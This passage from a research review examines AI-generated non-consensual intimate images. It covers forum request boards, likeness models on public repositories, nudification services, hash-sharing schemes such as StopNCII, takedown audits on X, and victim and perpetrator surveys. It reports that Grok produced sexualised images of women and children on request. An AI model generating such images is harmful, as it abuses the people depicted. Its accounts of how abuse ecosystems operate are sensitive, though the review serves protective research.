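Most people on the request board don't make the images themselves, perhaps because they can't. Cui and colleagues used face recognition to check whether a synthetic image of the requested person appeared in the same thread, and found one for 22.6 per cent of requests. They think the true rate is higher, because the software fails when a face is unclear.

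Sixty-one users who posted under a name and shared at least five items each posted 4,981 items between them, or 20.7 per cent of the total. One of them posted 780. These users also seem to have increased demand. They started the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most prolific of them opened new threads. Some offered paid work elsewhere, and some asked requesters for the target's name and their relationship to her, which makes the abuse more personal and the woman easier to identify.

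Stopping 61 people might remove a fifth of the supply for a time, but 17 of them also gave technical advice, so others may be able to take their place. Medeiros and colleagues found 172 named users who posted generated content on the other 4chan board. Before posting any, 71 of them had taken part in some other way, mostly in general discussion, and 40 of those 71 had exchanged posts with people who taught the techniques. The teaching may not have caused them to start posting content, since people who already want to make images are more likely to talk to those who know how.

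The true concentration is also unknown, because about 91 per cent of posts on the request board were anonymous. The remaining four fifths of the images could have come from a few dozen people or from thousands.

Medeiros and colleagues report a much lower success rate for requests, 3.7 per cent. They counted only direct replies that contained an image, a video or a resource such as a model, whereas Cui and colleagues searched the whole thread for a matching face. In both studies, most requests went unanswered. Neither study could follow the unsuccessful requesters, some of whom may have given up, while others may have paid a nudification service or learned to make the images themselves.

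### Fine-tuned variants on public repositories

Many of the variants that these forums discuss were first published on ordinary repositories. The two largest are Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind, and Civitai, which specialises in image generation. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 variants on Civitai that their makers had tagged "celebrity", a tag for models of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Makers uploaded almost 2,400 of them in December 2024 alone. They sometimes applied the tag to people who were not widely known, including a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

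The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on both repositories and judged from names and descriptions that about 2,080 reproduced a real person's likeness. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197. Women were the targets in 96 per cent of all these variants.

Download counts don't measure the number of victims or images, because one person may download fifty variants out of curiosity while another uses a single variant to make thousands of pictures. Many variants of real people may never be used to make a sexual image. Only 14.5 per cent of the celebrity variants on Civitai had the tag "sexy" and 0.2 per cent had "nude". These tags probably understate sexual use, because makers who advertised it risked breaking the site's rules. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't test what the variants would produce.

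Uploading to Civitai was even more concentrated than production on 4chan. The celebrity variants came from 2,804 users, one of whom had uploaded 975, while about half had uploaded only one. Tips from other users totalled roughly $1,500, too little to explain why people made so many. Civitai also let users offer payment for a particular model or image. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these paid requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323, or 7 per cent, were for depictions of real people. A small group of users made a disproportionate share of those requests. Closing a few hundred accounts could therefore have noticeably reduced both uploads and requests, at least until the users opened new ones.

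The two repositories had different rules. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, but seems to have acted mainly on reports, so almost 200 model variants depicting real people were still there in December 2024. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people on its pages, but did not clearly prohibit variants that could produce them, as long as the sample pictures were modest.

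Civitai was much stricter about children. It banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants designed to produce such images. The company also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. A researcher working from public names and tags could miss a disguised variant, but the contrast suggests that a repository can keep out most openly labelled material when it checks uploads and enforces a clear rule.

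### What deletion from the repositories achieved

In May 2025 Civitai removed the model variants that reproduced real people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro link Civitai's policy changes that spring to the scrutiny it expected under the Take It Down Act. Hugging Face had already banned such variants, so its problem was enforcing the ban.

The evidence on what followed is indirect. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models, variants and similar resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai. The timing is consistent with this, but their data begin on 9 June, after the removal, so they can't compare the rise with earlier activity. The June count is also low partly because the data cover only 22 days of that month.

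Cui and colleagues provide more direct evidence that deleted variants survive. They followed links on the request board to 4,216 variants that were still accessible, of which the publishers described 1,451 as sexual. Of these, 98.7 per cent were available through a single public archive that keeps copies of models removed elsewhere. Nearly all the archived variants had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. About 900 of them (63.0 per cent) had been deleted from their original host at least once, and all of those could still be downloaded.

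This does not mean that 63 per cent of deleted variants survive, because the researchers started from links that still worked and so could not sample variants that had vanished completely. The study also has no download counts from before and after deletion. Deletion may still reduce use, since a variant in a popular site's search results probably reaches more casual users than one in an archive they have never heard of.

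Cui and colleagues recommend that repositories focus on preventing publication, which makes sense because an archive cannot copy a variant that was never published. But even perfect prevention would do little to protect Anna. Of the sexual variants on the board, 864 reproduced a specific person, and 98.6 per cent of those depicted female celebrities. Some of the others, which reproduce a sexual scene or a type of person, could be used with anyone's photograph.

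### Nudification services

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudification websites in July 2024. The researchers had found 24 through charities and online rankings, but four went offline before the final audit. They recorded what each site offered and required of users, from the home page to account deletion. They uploaded no photographs, because even a stock photo or a picture of a team member would have gone to an operator they had no reason to trust. The audit therefore covers advertised features, which may not all work.

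Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Eighteen offered automatic undressing, one swapped faces, and one passed the photograph to a person who used AI tools. Nine could also put the person in the photograph into a sexual scene. Prices started at 6 cents an image, according to Cui and colleagues' account of the audit.

The sites had few safeguards. Ten said in their terms of service that the person in the photograph must have consented, but only seven mentioned consent where a user would normally see it. Six never asked users to confirm that they were adults. Only seven required the person in the photograph to be an adult, and all seven put this in the terms of service, which few customers read. Such statements may help the operator in court, but they do not prevent misuse, because the site cannot tell whether a user is telling the truth.

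Gibson and colleagues could not identify the models behind the websites. Ding and Suresh describe nearly 200 nudification programs as built on open-source models, which would explain why a refusal by OpenAI or Google has no effect on them. There are fewer independent systems than websites, because five of the 20 sites sold programmatic access to their generator for other businesses to build services on. Closing a website that resells someone else's generator leaves the generator running, while closing the supplier could disable several websites at once.

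Services also pay other people to find customers. In a USENIX article, the audit team reports commissions of up to 50 per cent. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments about commercial nudification apps in six Reddit communities. Two thirds contained a referral link, which earns the poster a reward when someone follows it. Only one of the 3,683 contained the word "consent".

Most of these promoters posted only a few times, so banning the busiest accounts would have removed little of the advertising. Withdrawing the reward may work better. In October 2025 the company behind the most-mentioned app gave itself the right to end its reward programme and cancel credits. Mentions of the app soon dwindled, and many of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. This was only one app, and the decision was the company's own, but the decline suggests that much of the promotion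 depended on the reward.

Estimates of the size of the business are rough. One site claimed more than 100,000 users a day, which may be just advertising. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* gives a better-defined figure of 1.98 million visits in October 2025 to the main address of one leading service. The same person can make many visits, and some visitors leave without making an image. Earlier that year, Indicator audited 85 services and estimated their combined income at up to about $36 million a year. It is also hard to infer the number of images from income, since that sum would pay for 600 million images at 6 cents each or 36 million at a dollar each.

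People can also hire someone to make sexual AI content. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of such content on a well-known freelance marketplace, of which 82.8 per cent included features that could be used for deepfakes. Some sellers would train a sexual model to order, so customers didn't need to know how to fine-tune one themselves. The figures don't show how many orders involved a real person without consent, because many sellers catered to people who run accounts on adult platforms. Three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025, so the trade was new and probably growing.

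The motives of people who use nudify tools affect how easily a safeguard can deter them. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) analysed requests and online discussions and found that a wish for control and power was more fundamental than sexual gratification. Many posters wanted to publicly humiliate the women they targeted. A man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend has more reason to look for another app when one disappears than someone who is merely curious.

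### Where users went after closures

Reddit's main face-swapping community had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018. Many members moved to MrDeepFakes, which opened a week later. Researchers eventually counted 1,880 people who had posted media there. The difference between these figures is not a count of people who gave up, because most forum subscribers only read, and many would have visited the new site without posting. Nobody followed individual users from one site to the other, so the share who moved is unknown.

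The closure of MrDeepFakes in May 2025 is better documented, mainly in a study of three other forums by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. The table shows the average difference over the next 23 weeks between the actual number of posts and the number they estimated from each forum's other pornography.

| Forum section | Extra posts per week | Rank in placebo test |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A, AI and fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
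| Forum B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Forum B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Forum B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan request board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The placebo test repeats the calculation for sections that the events should not have affected. If many of those also differ greatly from their estimates, the result may be due to chance. Three of the five sections in the table differed from their estimates by more than any comparison section did. For 4chan, however, only ten sections were ranked, so a section would rank first by chance one time in ten. The site was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote, which makes its normal level of activity harder to estimate.

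Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the increases as displacement. Displacement from MrDeepFakes probably explains some of the growth, but it can't explain all of it. MrDeepFakes had about 49,000 posts in its lifetime, an average of fewer than 200 a week, while Forum A alone gained 737 a week. Even if every MrDeepFakes contributor had moved to Forum A and kept posting at the old rate, most of the increase would remain. The comparison is rough because one post may contain a long video and another a single picture.

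Better tools could account for part of the increase. Wan, the open-weight video model that dominated the later 4chan sample, came out in early 2025, and activity on Forum A began to exceed the estimate in mid-March. A new video model would increase posting in a section for AI fakes but have little effect on one for ordinary amateur photographs, so the statistical method cannot separate its effect from that of the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also mention new British platform rules, which took effect in March, as a possible influence.

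The results rule out a large and lasting fall in activity on these three forums. They don't show how many people stopped altogether when MrDeepFakes closed, or whether total activity would have grown faster if it had stayed open. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) compared EU countries and found that explicit bans on sexual deepfakes appeared to have a mild deterrent effect.

Several long-standing 4chan members in the study by Medeiros and colleagues said they kept their more extreme images for private encrypted groups, and some gave American legislation as the reason. Images in these groups may be seen by fewer strangers than those on a public forum, but they are also harder to find and remove.

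## Audits of hash sharing and takedown in operation

Once her picture is on a public forum, Anna can ask the forum to remove it and add its hash to a list so that other platforms can recognise copies. The organisations that run the two main lists publish some figures about their work, and researchers have tested how one large platform responds to reports.

### A case at StopNCII

Meta and the British charity SWGfL developed StopNCII, which opened in December 2021 and is free for adults worldwide. To start a case, a user chooses the picture on their phone and answers a few questions, such as whether they are the person shown and whether the picture includes nudity or a sexual act. Synthetic images qualify on the same terms as real ones. A program on the phone computes the hash, and only the hash leaves the phone. The user then receives a case number and a PIN. StopNCII keeps no record of who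 the user is, so it cannot replace these if they are lost.

StopNCII sends the hash to its member platforms, including any that join later, and they compare new uploads with it. When an upload matches, the platform checks the picture against its own rules and decides what to do, according to StopNCII's *FAQ*. The person who opened the case can look up whether a platform has blocked the picture, though updates may take three to five days, and can also withdraw the case. A platform that already knows about the picture may keep blocking it after the case is withdrawn.

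The *FAQ* advises people whose pictures are already online to report them to the platform first. Anna has only seen the picture on the forum. If she reports it and the forum deletes it before she has saved a copy, she will have nothing to hash.

### Take It Down

Take It Down, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), is for people who were under 18 in the picture, even if they are adults now. Users can stay anonymous, and NCMEC passes the picture's hash to participating platforms.

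NCMEC's *Take It Down* tells users to hash only pictures they already have and warns them not to download one in order to submit it. This makes sense for a girl who still has the photo of herself that she sent a boyfriend, but a girl who has seen a fake of herself on a classmate's screen has no file to hash. She can still report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, a hotline for suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC also cautions that platforms may have limited ability to remove pictures posted before they received the hash.

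### What the totals measure

By 26 November 2025, people had used StopNCII to protect 2 million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, in more than 785,000 cases, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The number of people is probably lower than the number of cases, because a user can submit at most 20 hashes at a time and cannot add images to an existing case. Someone with 50 images has to open at least three cases.

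These totals show how many people looked for help, but a hash protects someone only when somebody tries to upload a matching picture to a member platform. SWGfL also counts these matches, and by the end of August 2025 members had confirmed 37,772 and blocked those pictures from their services. The list then held 1,850,816 hashes. Even if each match involved a different picture, only 2 per cent of the hashes had led to a recorded block.

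The other 98 per cent did not necessarily fail. Many people hash a picture because someone has threatened to post it, and some of those threats are never carried out. Other pictures may have been posted on sites outside the scheme, or on member platforms in a cropped version that the hash did not match. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations, only the first of which is good news for the victim.

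Microsoft began using StopNCII's hashes to filter Bing's image results in March 2024, and by August it had acted on 268,899 images. This is seven times the number of confirmed matches that SWGfL reported for all members a year later, so the two organisations are presumably counting different things. SWGfL counted pictures that members had blocked and confirmed as abusive. A search engine may find one listed picture at hundreds of web addresses and hide every result. Hiding a result leaves the picture on the site that hosts it, where anyone with the address can still see it.

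Nobody has published a count of the listed pictures that got past a member's checks, so outsiders cannot calculate recall in practice. They also can't tell how many views the blocks prevented, which probably matters more to Anna than the number of blocks. A blocked upload might have reached ten people or a million, and the person who tried to upload the picture may also have posted it somewhere else. NCMEC's description of Take It Down gives no totals for hashes or matches.

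### Services outside the lists

StopNCII is voluntary to join and had 15 partner platforms in autumn 2025. Bluesky, F2F.com and SafetyKit joined that November. OnlyFans, Bing and Google Search also use its hashes. Membership now has two levels. Programme Partners use the hashes and take part in working groups and summits, while Approved Participants only use the hashes. StopNCII's descriptions of these levels don't include a duty to publish how many uploads a company blocked.

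Engineering work doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for a company of any size. The chief executive of OnlyFans told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that the first phase took about 80 hours of engineering time and maintenance took four or five hours a month. A volunteer who runs a small forum might still find this too much. A site whose users come to trade abusive pictures has no reason to join.

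StopNCII does not cover encrypted messengers such as WhatsApp and Signal, because their operators cannot see the pictures people send. It covers only public posts, stories and videos. If Ben and his six friends used an encrypted group, the hash would not have stopped any of them from receiving or forwarding the picture.

These gaps matter most for people who are not famous, whose images rarely left the original thread on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues followed. Someone who wants to humiliate Anna needs to reach only the people who know her, and can do so in a group chat and on one forum, so the picture may never reach a platform that has its hash.

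### Fifty reports to X

A hash mainly helps against future uploads, so Anna normally has to report a picture that is already online to get it removed. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how X handled such reports when no US federal law required platforms to remove intimate images.

The researchers generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They opened ten X accounts and posted all five pictures from each, making 50 posts. They waited at least ten days, which gave X time to find the pictures by itself, and then reported every post through X's online forms. In 25 reports, the supposed victim claimed to own the copyright. In the other 25, she wrote that the picture showed her and that she did not consent to it.

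X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, and took 20 hours on average. It removed none of the 25 reported for non-consensual nudity during the three weeks that the researchers watched. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright, but took no action against the five reported for non-consensual nudity, although its policy called for immediate and permanent suspension.

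X processed the copyright reports in batches and removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other. If it handled the nudity reports in the same way, the researchers observed about five decisions on them, not 25. Five failures in a row would happen one time in 20 even if X normally removed 45 per cent of such pictures, so the true removal rate may have been well above zero. The difference between the two routes is much less likely to be due to chance. Five removals out of five for copyright reports and none out of five for nudity reports would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

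Besides the type of complaint, the nudity form's request for official identification may have contributed. The copyright form included no such request, and an invented woman has no genuine document to offer. But X never replied to ask for one, although it did ask for more information in an earlier trial when the researchers sent a copyright report that was too brief.

The test also covered only one platform and only pictures of young white women posted by accounts with few followers. The posts averaged eight views in three weeks. X might have acted sooner on a picture that thousands of people had seen and reported.

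Copyright is a poor substitute for a working privacy procedure. It normally belongs to the person who took a photograph, and Anna did not make the synthetic picture and may not have taken the birthday photograph either. X also forwards the details in a copyright complaint, including the complainant's full name, email address and street address, to the user who posted the picture, so Anna would be giving her address to a stranger who has posted a fake nude of her.

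Li told the University of Michigan's news service that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). The audit supports this for X, but platforms sometimes act without a legal duty, as when companies joined StopNCII voluntarily. Li also warned that a law requiring fast removal could lead platforms to remove legitimate pictures.

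Such a law has applied in the United States since 19 May 2026, so the audit describes earlier conditions. Nobody appears to have published a repeat since. Outside checks can also be difficult. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into non-consensual sexual images on the platform.

The more recent evidence is indirect. After WIRED asked about the sexualised Grok pictures it had found in June 2026, some became unavailable and X removed individual posts for breaking its rules, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). A magazine preparing a critical article may well get a faster response than Anna would. In September, the New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that X still carried child abuse material, according to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re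 átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*. This is worrying because platforms have had hash lists for such material for years, but it doesn't measure how quickly X now responds to a report about an adult.

### Reporting with and without help

Reporting is also hard on victims. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims of NCII for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*. They found that reporting forms forced complicated experiences into narrow categories, and that platforms responded inconsistently and often took no meaningful action. Thirteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they suggest that real victims can also meet the silence that invented victims met from X in the audit.

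Specialists may get better results. The Revenge Porn Helpline, which SWGfL also runs, has a removal rate of over 90 per cent and has had more than 300,000 images taken down, according to SWGfL's *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*. Its staff know which form to use and whom to contact when a form gets no answer. However, the rate has no time limit, so a picture removed after two months may count the same as one removed after a day. Much of the harm may occur before a late removal, since attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours, according to research cited by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

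Even a successful report may remove only one copy. Before the main audit, the researchers posted the same picture more than once and reported one of the posts as a copyright violation. X removed that post but left the duplicates up, including those on the same account. Anna would therefore have had to find and report every copy herself, although X already had the picture and could have searched for other copies.

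### How long the Grok pictures stayed up

Grok's own account had posted the sexualised images on X, so in January 2026 X did not need to wait for a victim to report them. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), staff checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18 in each of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample.

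Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that 29 of the 101 images were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January. Grok had made them between 29 December and 8 January, so they had been available for one to two and a half weeks. One was a selfie a child had taken before school, which a user had asked Grok to alter to show her in a bikini.

The sample had only 101 images, so the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. If the Center's estimate of 23,000 such images is right, between about 5,000 and 9,000 of them were still up that day. The other 72 sampled images were no longer accessible in posts, but there is no record of when they disappeared or whether anyone had reported them, so the count measures how many images stayed up rather than how fast X responds to reports.

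Engadget reported that some pictures remained available after X had removed the posts, because their direct web addresses still worked. An image file has its own address, separate from the post that displays it, so if a platform deletes only the post, anyone with the file's address can still open the picture. Comparing new uploads with a hash list doesn't fix this, because the file is already on the platform's servers and the platform has to delete it as well as the post.

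X could have done more here than an ordinary host because its own system generated every picture. It could have stored a hash of each one when it was made. Once reviewers found a picture of a child in a bikini, X could have used the hash to look for copies and block new uploads, without the child or her parents having to do anything.

### When the victim does not know, or has no copy

StopNCII accepts hashes only from the person shown in the image, who must still have a copy. A friend who discovers a fake cannot submit it on that person's behalf. These rules limit misuse and avoid spreading the image further, but they exclude anyone who doesn't know that an image of them exists. They suit a photograph that a woman took and sent to a partner better than a synthetic image, because someone else makes the synthetic image and she usually never has the original.

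The problem also affects victims of real recordings. Two women whose former partners had raped them while they were unconscious told ITV News that images had been taken without their knowledge. One described other women who now feel they need to search the internet for pictures of themselves, according to STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*.

Ofcom replied that a victim would need to report a picture only once, because the hash could then go to every site covered by its new recommendation. That would spare Anna a lot of repeated work. It does not help a woman who has never seen the picture, and somebody still has to find the first copy. Ofcom also admitted that technology companies' compliance was "not where we would want it to be".

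### Sharing hashes of what platforms remove

To address part of this problem, SWGfL's *Closing the Gaps* proposes that platforms compute a perceptual hash of each abusive image they remove and add it to StopNCII. Other members could then block copies even if the victim has no file. If a moderator on one member platform recognised the picture of Anna as abusive, the others could block it before she had heard of it. SWGfL considers this the only realistic safeguard against the speed and volume of synthetic images.

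Members were testing such an exchange in autumn 2025, and SWGfL expected to put it into full use soon afterwards. The charity is also developing a pilot for a Global Clearing Centre, which would automate reports among support organisations in different countries. Search engines could send the centre the addresses of abusive pictures they find, and the centre could then ask the hosts to remove the pictures, which would go further than hiding the search results.

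The proposal suits synthetic images because Anna would not need to hold a copy. But a member would still have to find the picture first, and could not find one in a 4chan thread or encrypted chat unless someone had shared it elsewhere. "The only realistic safeguard" is therefore too strong a claim, since a generator that refuses Ben's request prevents the picture from being made at all.

Sharing hashes also spreads mistakes. If a platform wrongly removes a photograph that an adult performer posted of herself, she loses one post and can appeal to that platform. But if the platform also adds the hash to a shared list, a dozen others may block the photograph, though none of them made the original decision. A strict legal deadline could add to such errors, because a hurried moderator may remove a doubtful picture to be safe.

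### False entries on the list

Someone can also add a picture to the list dishonestly. StopNCII never sees the picture, so it has to rely on the user's answers. A person could try to suppress an embarrassing but fully clothed photograph of a politician, or a rival performer's advertising pictures, by claiming that they are intimate images of himself or herself.

The main protection is the review after a match. A moderator who sees a clothed politician should let the upload through, and members can tag the hash as a false positive for others to see. A performer's picture is harder to judge because it is sexual and the moderator cannot tell who submitted the hash. SWGfL knows of no malicious use and has received no complaints from members about false positives. This is encouraging about the matched pictures that moderators have examined, but it is little evidence about most of the list, because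 nobody looks at a picture until someone tries to upload it.

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* distinguishes between verified and unverified hashes. A hash is verified if someone determined that the image was abusive before the hash entered the database. Most hashes that victims submit to StopNCII are unverified, since nobody else sees the image. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) covers how much of the matched content people should review.

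StopNCII is introducing tags that let small platforms prioritize hashes that a member or a trusted charity has confirmed. A forum with two moderators could then act on a match with less checking. This adds a delay, because someone has to see the picture and confirm it before the tag goes out. Larger platforms can keep using victims' hashes immediately and review the matches themselves, which is safer for someone whose former partner has threatened to post a picture that evening.

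## Surveys and helpline records: at which step people are harmed

Upload checks and takedown work only once somebody tries to post a picture. By then, Anna's picture had already been on Ben's phone and in a group chat, and other pictures never go beyond a phone or a group chat. How much each safeguard can prevent therefore depends on whether the harm begins when someone makes the picture, uses it as a threat, or spreads it.

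### How many adults report it

In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in mid-2023. They recruited at least 1,600 people from YouGov's panels in each of ten countries: the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea and six in Europe (Spain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Poland). They asked respondents whether anyone had done any of five things to them without permission since they turned 18, and 22.6 per cent reported at least one. Some reported more than one: 14.5 per cent said someone had threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them, 12.3 per cent said someone had posted, sent or shown one, and 8.0 per cent said someone had digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way.

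That last question covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. The researchers asked those who answered yes whether the result was a deepfake video, and only 1.2 per cent of all respondents said that someone had made one. That is less than a sixth of the rate for the broader question, but it leaves out AI-made still images, which are the main product of nudification services. The reported rate for all synthetic images therefore probably lay between the two figures.

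In *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026) surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about their own behaviour. They chose these countries because of heavy traffic to deepfake pornography there. Overall, 3.2 per cent admitted making, sharing or threatening to share an AI-generated sexual image of someone without permission, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. The rate was 6.1 per cent in the United Kingdom, 3.5 in Australia and 2.6 in the United States. The combined figure is close to the American one, presumably because larger countries counted for more.

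Rare behaviour is hard to measure with surveys. If 1 per cent of the people who had never done it ticked "yes" by mistake, they would account for about 30 per cent of the apparent perpetrators. Shame and fear of the law lead some actual perpetrators to tick "no", and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Teenagers

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) describes the child-protection organisation's autumn 2024 online survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. Among those aged 13 to 17, 6 per cent said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 10 per cent said they knew a victim personally. Only about 46 teenagers make up the 6 per cent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 8 per cent from sampling error alone. The 10 per cent can't be used to estimate the number of victims, because everyone in a school may know the same girl. Thorn recruited the under-18s through their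 parents or carers, so some may not have disclosed their experiences.

Surveys that ask about making such images give higher figures but use a looser definition. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* found that 8 per cent of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had made AI sexual content (11 per cent of boys and 4 per cent of girls). This figure includes pictures of fictional characters and of the teenagers themselves, so it isn't a perpetration rate. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* adds that nearly one in five had made such content or knew someone who had, and that nearly two thirds of this group said the images involved people they knew. Another Common Sense Media summary describes the people in these images as "themselves or people they know", so the share showing someone else may be smaller.

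The newest national figures are from Australia. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*, published in July 2026, presents a survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18. More than one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse in the survey involved AI, which does not mean that more than one in four teenagers experienced such abuse.

### The victims a helpline doesn't hear from

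Records from the British Revenge Porn Helpline, which SWGfL runs for adults, give a very different impression. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* counts 24,786 reports in 2025, about 11 per cent more than in 2024. Of these, 20,396 were chatbot sessions and 4,390 were direct contacts, mostly by email or phone. Only 63 reports were about sharing synthetic images, up from 58 in 2024. If all 63 were direct contacts, they made up 1.4 per cent of direct contacts.

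Mortimer, head of support services at SWGfL, doesn't believe the number reflects reality. In Forensic Focus' *Sophie Mortimer, Revenge Porn Helpline Manager, SWGfL*, she says the helpline thinks the vast majority of victims don't know the images exist. This is plausible, particularly as more than half of the targets Cui and colleagues found on 4chan were not celebrities. But the helpline's records can't confirm it, because people who don't know about an image don't call. The count also leaves out images that someone made but didn't share.

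The victims who call the helpline differ from those in the surveys. Women make up 84 per cent of people who had synthetic images of them shared, according to the Revenge Porn Helpline's *How intimate image abuse predominantly affects women in the UK* (2026). In the ten-country survey, men were more likely than women to report an altered image (9.4 against 6.6 per cent). Umbach, Henry and Beard suggest that women may be less likely to find out about the images, for instance when men pass them around among themselves. Women also reported more harm, which gives them more reason to call.

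SWGfL has estimated how many women never reach it. The charity starts with 26,064,118 adult women in the UK. It takes from a 2023 police report that 8.3 per cent experience gender-based violence each year, and from the domestic abuse charity Refuge that 17 per cent of such cases involve intimate images:

26,064,118 × 0.083 × 0.17 ≈ 368,000

SWGfL published a figure of 369,272, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. The helpline helped about 9,000 women in 2023, roughly one in 41 of the estimated total.

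The estimate depends on the second percentage in the multiplication, which is Refuge's figure. That figure comes from a report on online harassment, and SWGfL applies it to all women who experience violence of any kind, who may be a different group. SWGfL checks the result against reports of CSAM per child in five countries, which come to a similar percentage, but the two percentages measure different things, so their similarity doesn't confirm either. The estimate may still be of the right order of magnitude, though it covers real and synthetic images together. Applying the helpline's 1.4 per cent to it would give about 5,300 women a year affected by synthetic images, but this number would repeat the undercount Mortimer describes.

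### Images that someone makes and keeps

Umbach, Henry and Shelby point out in *AI-Generated Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that counts of material online miss images that are not widely shared. Perpetrators are the best source on these images. In the ten-country survey, 1.0 per cent of respondents admitted making a deepfake sexual video of someone and 0.7 per cent admitted posting or sending one. Even if everyone who shared a video had also made one, three in ten makers had not shared any. This minimum is rough because the percentages are small and their margins of error overlap. Victims reported sharing about as often as making (1.3 and 1.2 per cent), as one would expect if people mostly learn of a video because somebody shares it.

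The motives that perpetrators gave in 2026 also suggest that many made images without planning to publish them. People who made images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, while those who shared them mostly said it was for fun or a joke. Twenty-two per cent of makers and 26 per cent of sharers said they wanted to destroy the victim's reputation. People may well be more willing to admit to curiosity than to malice. But if even half of those who cited curiosity told the truth, many of them resemble the casual users whom a generator's refusal might stop.

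People who share images to show off need an audience, but it can be small. Of the people who had shared images, 56 per cent said the images showed men and 41 per cent said they showed women, whereas researchers find more images of women on public sites. Jokes among male friends would explain this difference, and such pictures could easily stay in a private chat where no software compares them with a hash list.

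Only a few interviews describe the tools and circumstances involved. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make AI sexual content, recruited from communities that forbid non-consensual images, but three disclosed making such images. Their targets included acquaintances, strangers and celebrities, and their methods ranged from nudification services and face-swapping to fine-tuned models and general tools whose safeguards they had bypassed. The motives they mentioned were sexual gratification, boredom, status in a community and payment. Three interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but no single safeguard on a generator would have covered all their methods.

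In *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) presented short hypothetical cases to 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned synthetic intimate images, but found those for purely personal use less unacceptable than those meant for distribution. Culture Reframed summarises research that also found participants judged deepfakes more leniently when the maker wanted them for his own gratification.

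People in those studies judged what happened to somebody else, but Brigham, Wei and colleagues, in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 Americans to imagine deepfakes of themselves. The respondents strongly opposed making such content and opposed sharing it even more. Other surveys ask about the two acts together. Turner reports that in a police-commissioned British survey of 1,700 people, a quarter were neutral about creating and sharing sexual deepfakes or saw nothing wrong with it. Because the question combined the two acts, the answers don't show what people thought of each one.

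Attitude surveys measure blame rather than suffering. Suppose Ben makes a synthetic intimate image of Anna and keeps it on his phone. People who think the image violates Anna's control over her own body will say he wronged her by making it, while those who count only what she experiences will say nothing has happened to her yet, though the file can still leak. The argument that harm begins at production is stronger for children. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) lists harms connected with production itself, including new abuse images of known survivors and the use of synthetic images in grooming and extortion.

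### Threats

Threats were the most common of the five experiences in the ten-country survey. Of the respondents, 14.5 per cent had received a threat and 12.3 per cent knew that someone had shared an image of them, so at least one in seven of those threatened reported no sharing. The real proportion is probably higher, because some people whose images were shared had received no threat. Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, reports that 4.8 per cent of the same sample admitted making such a threat.

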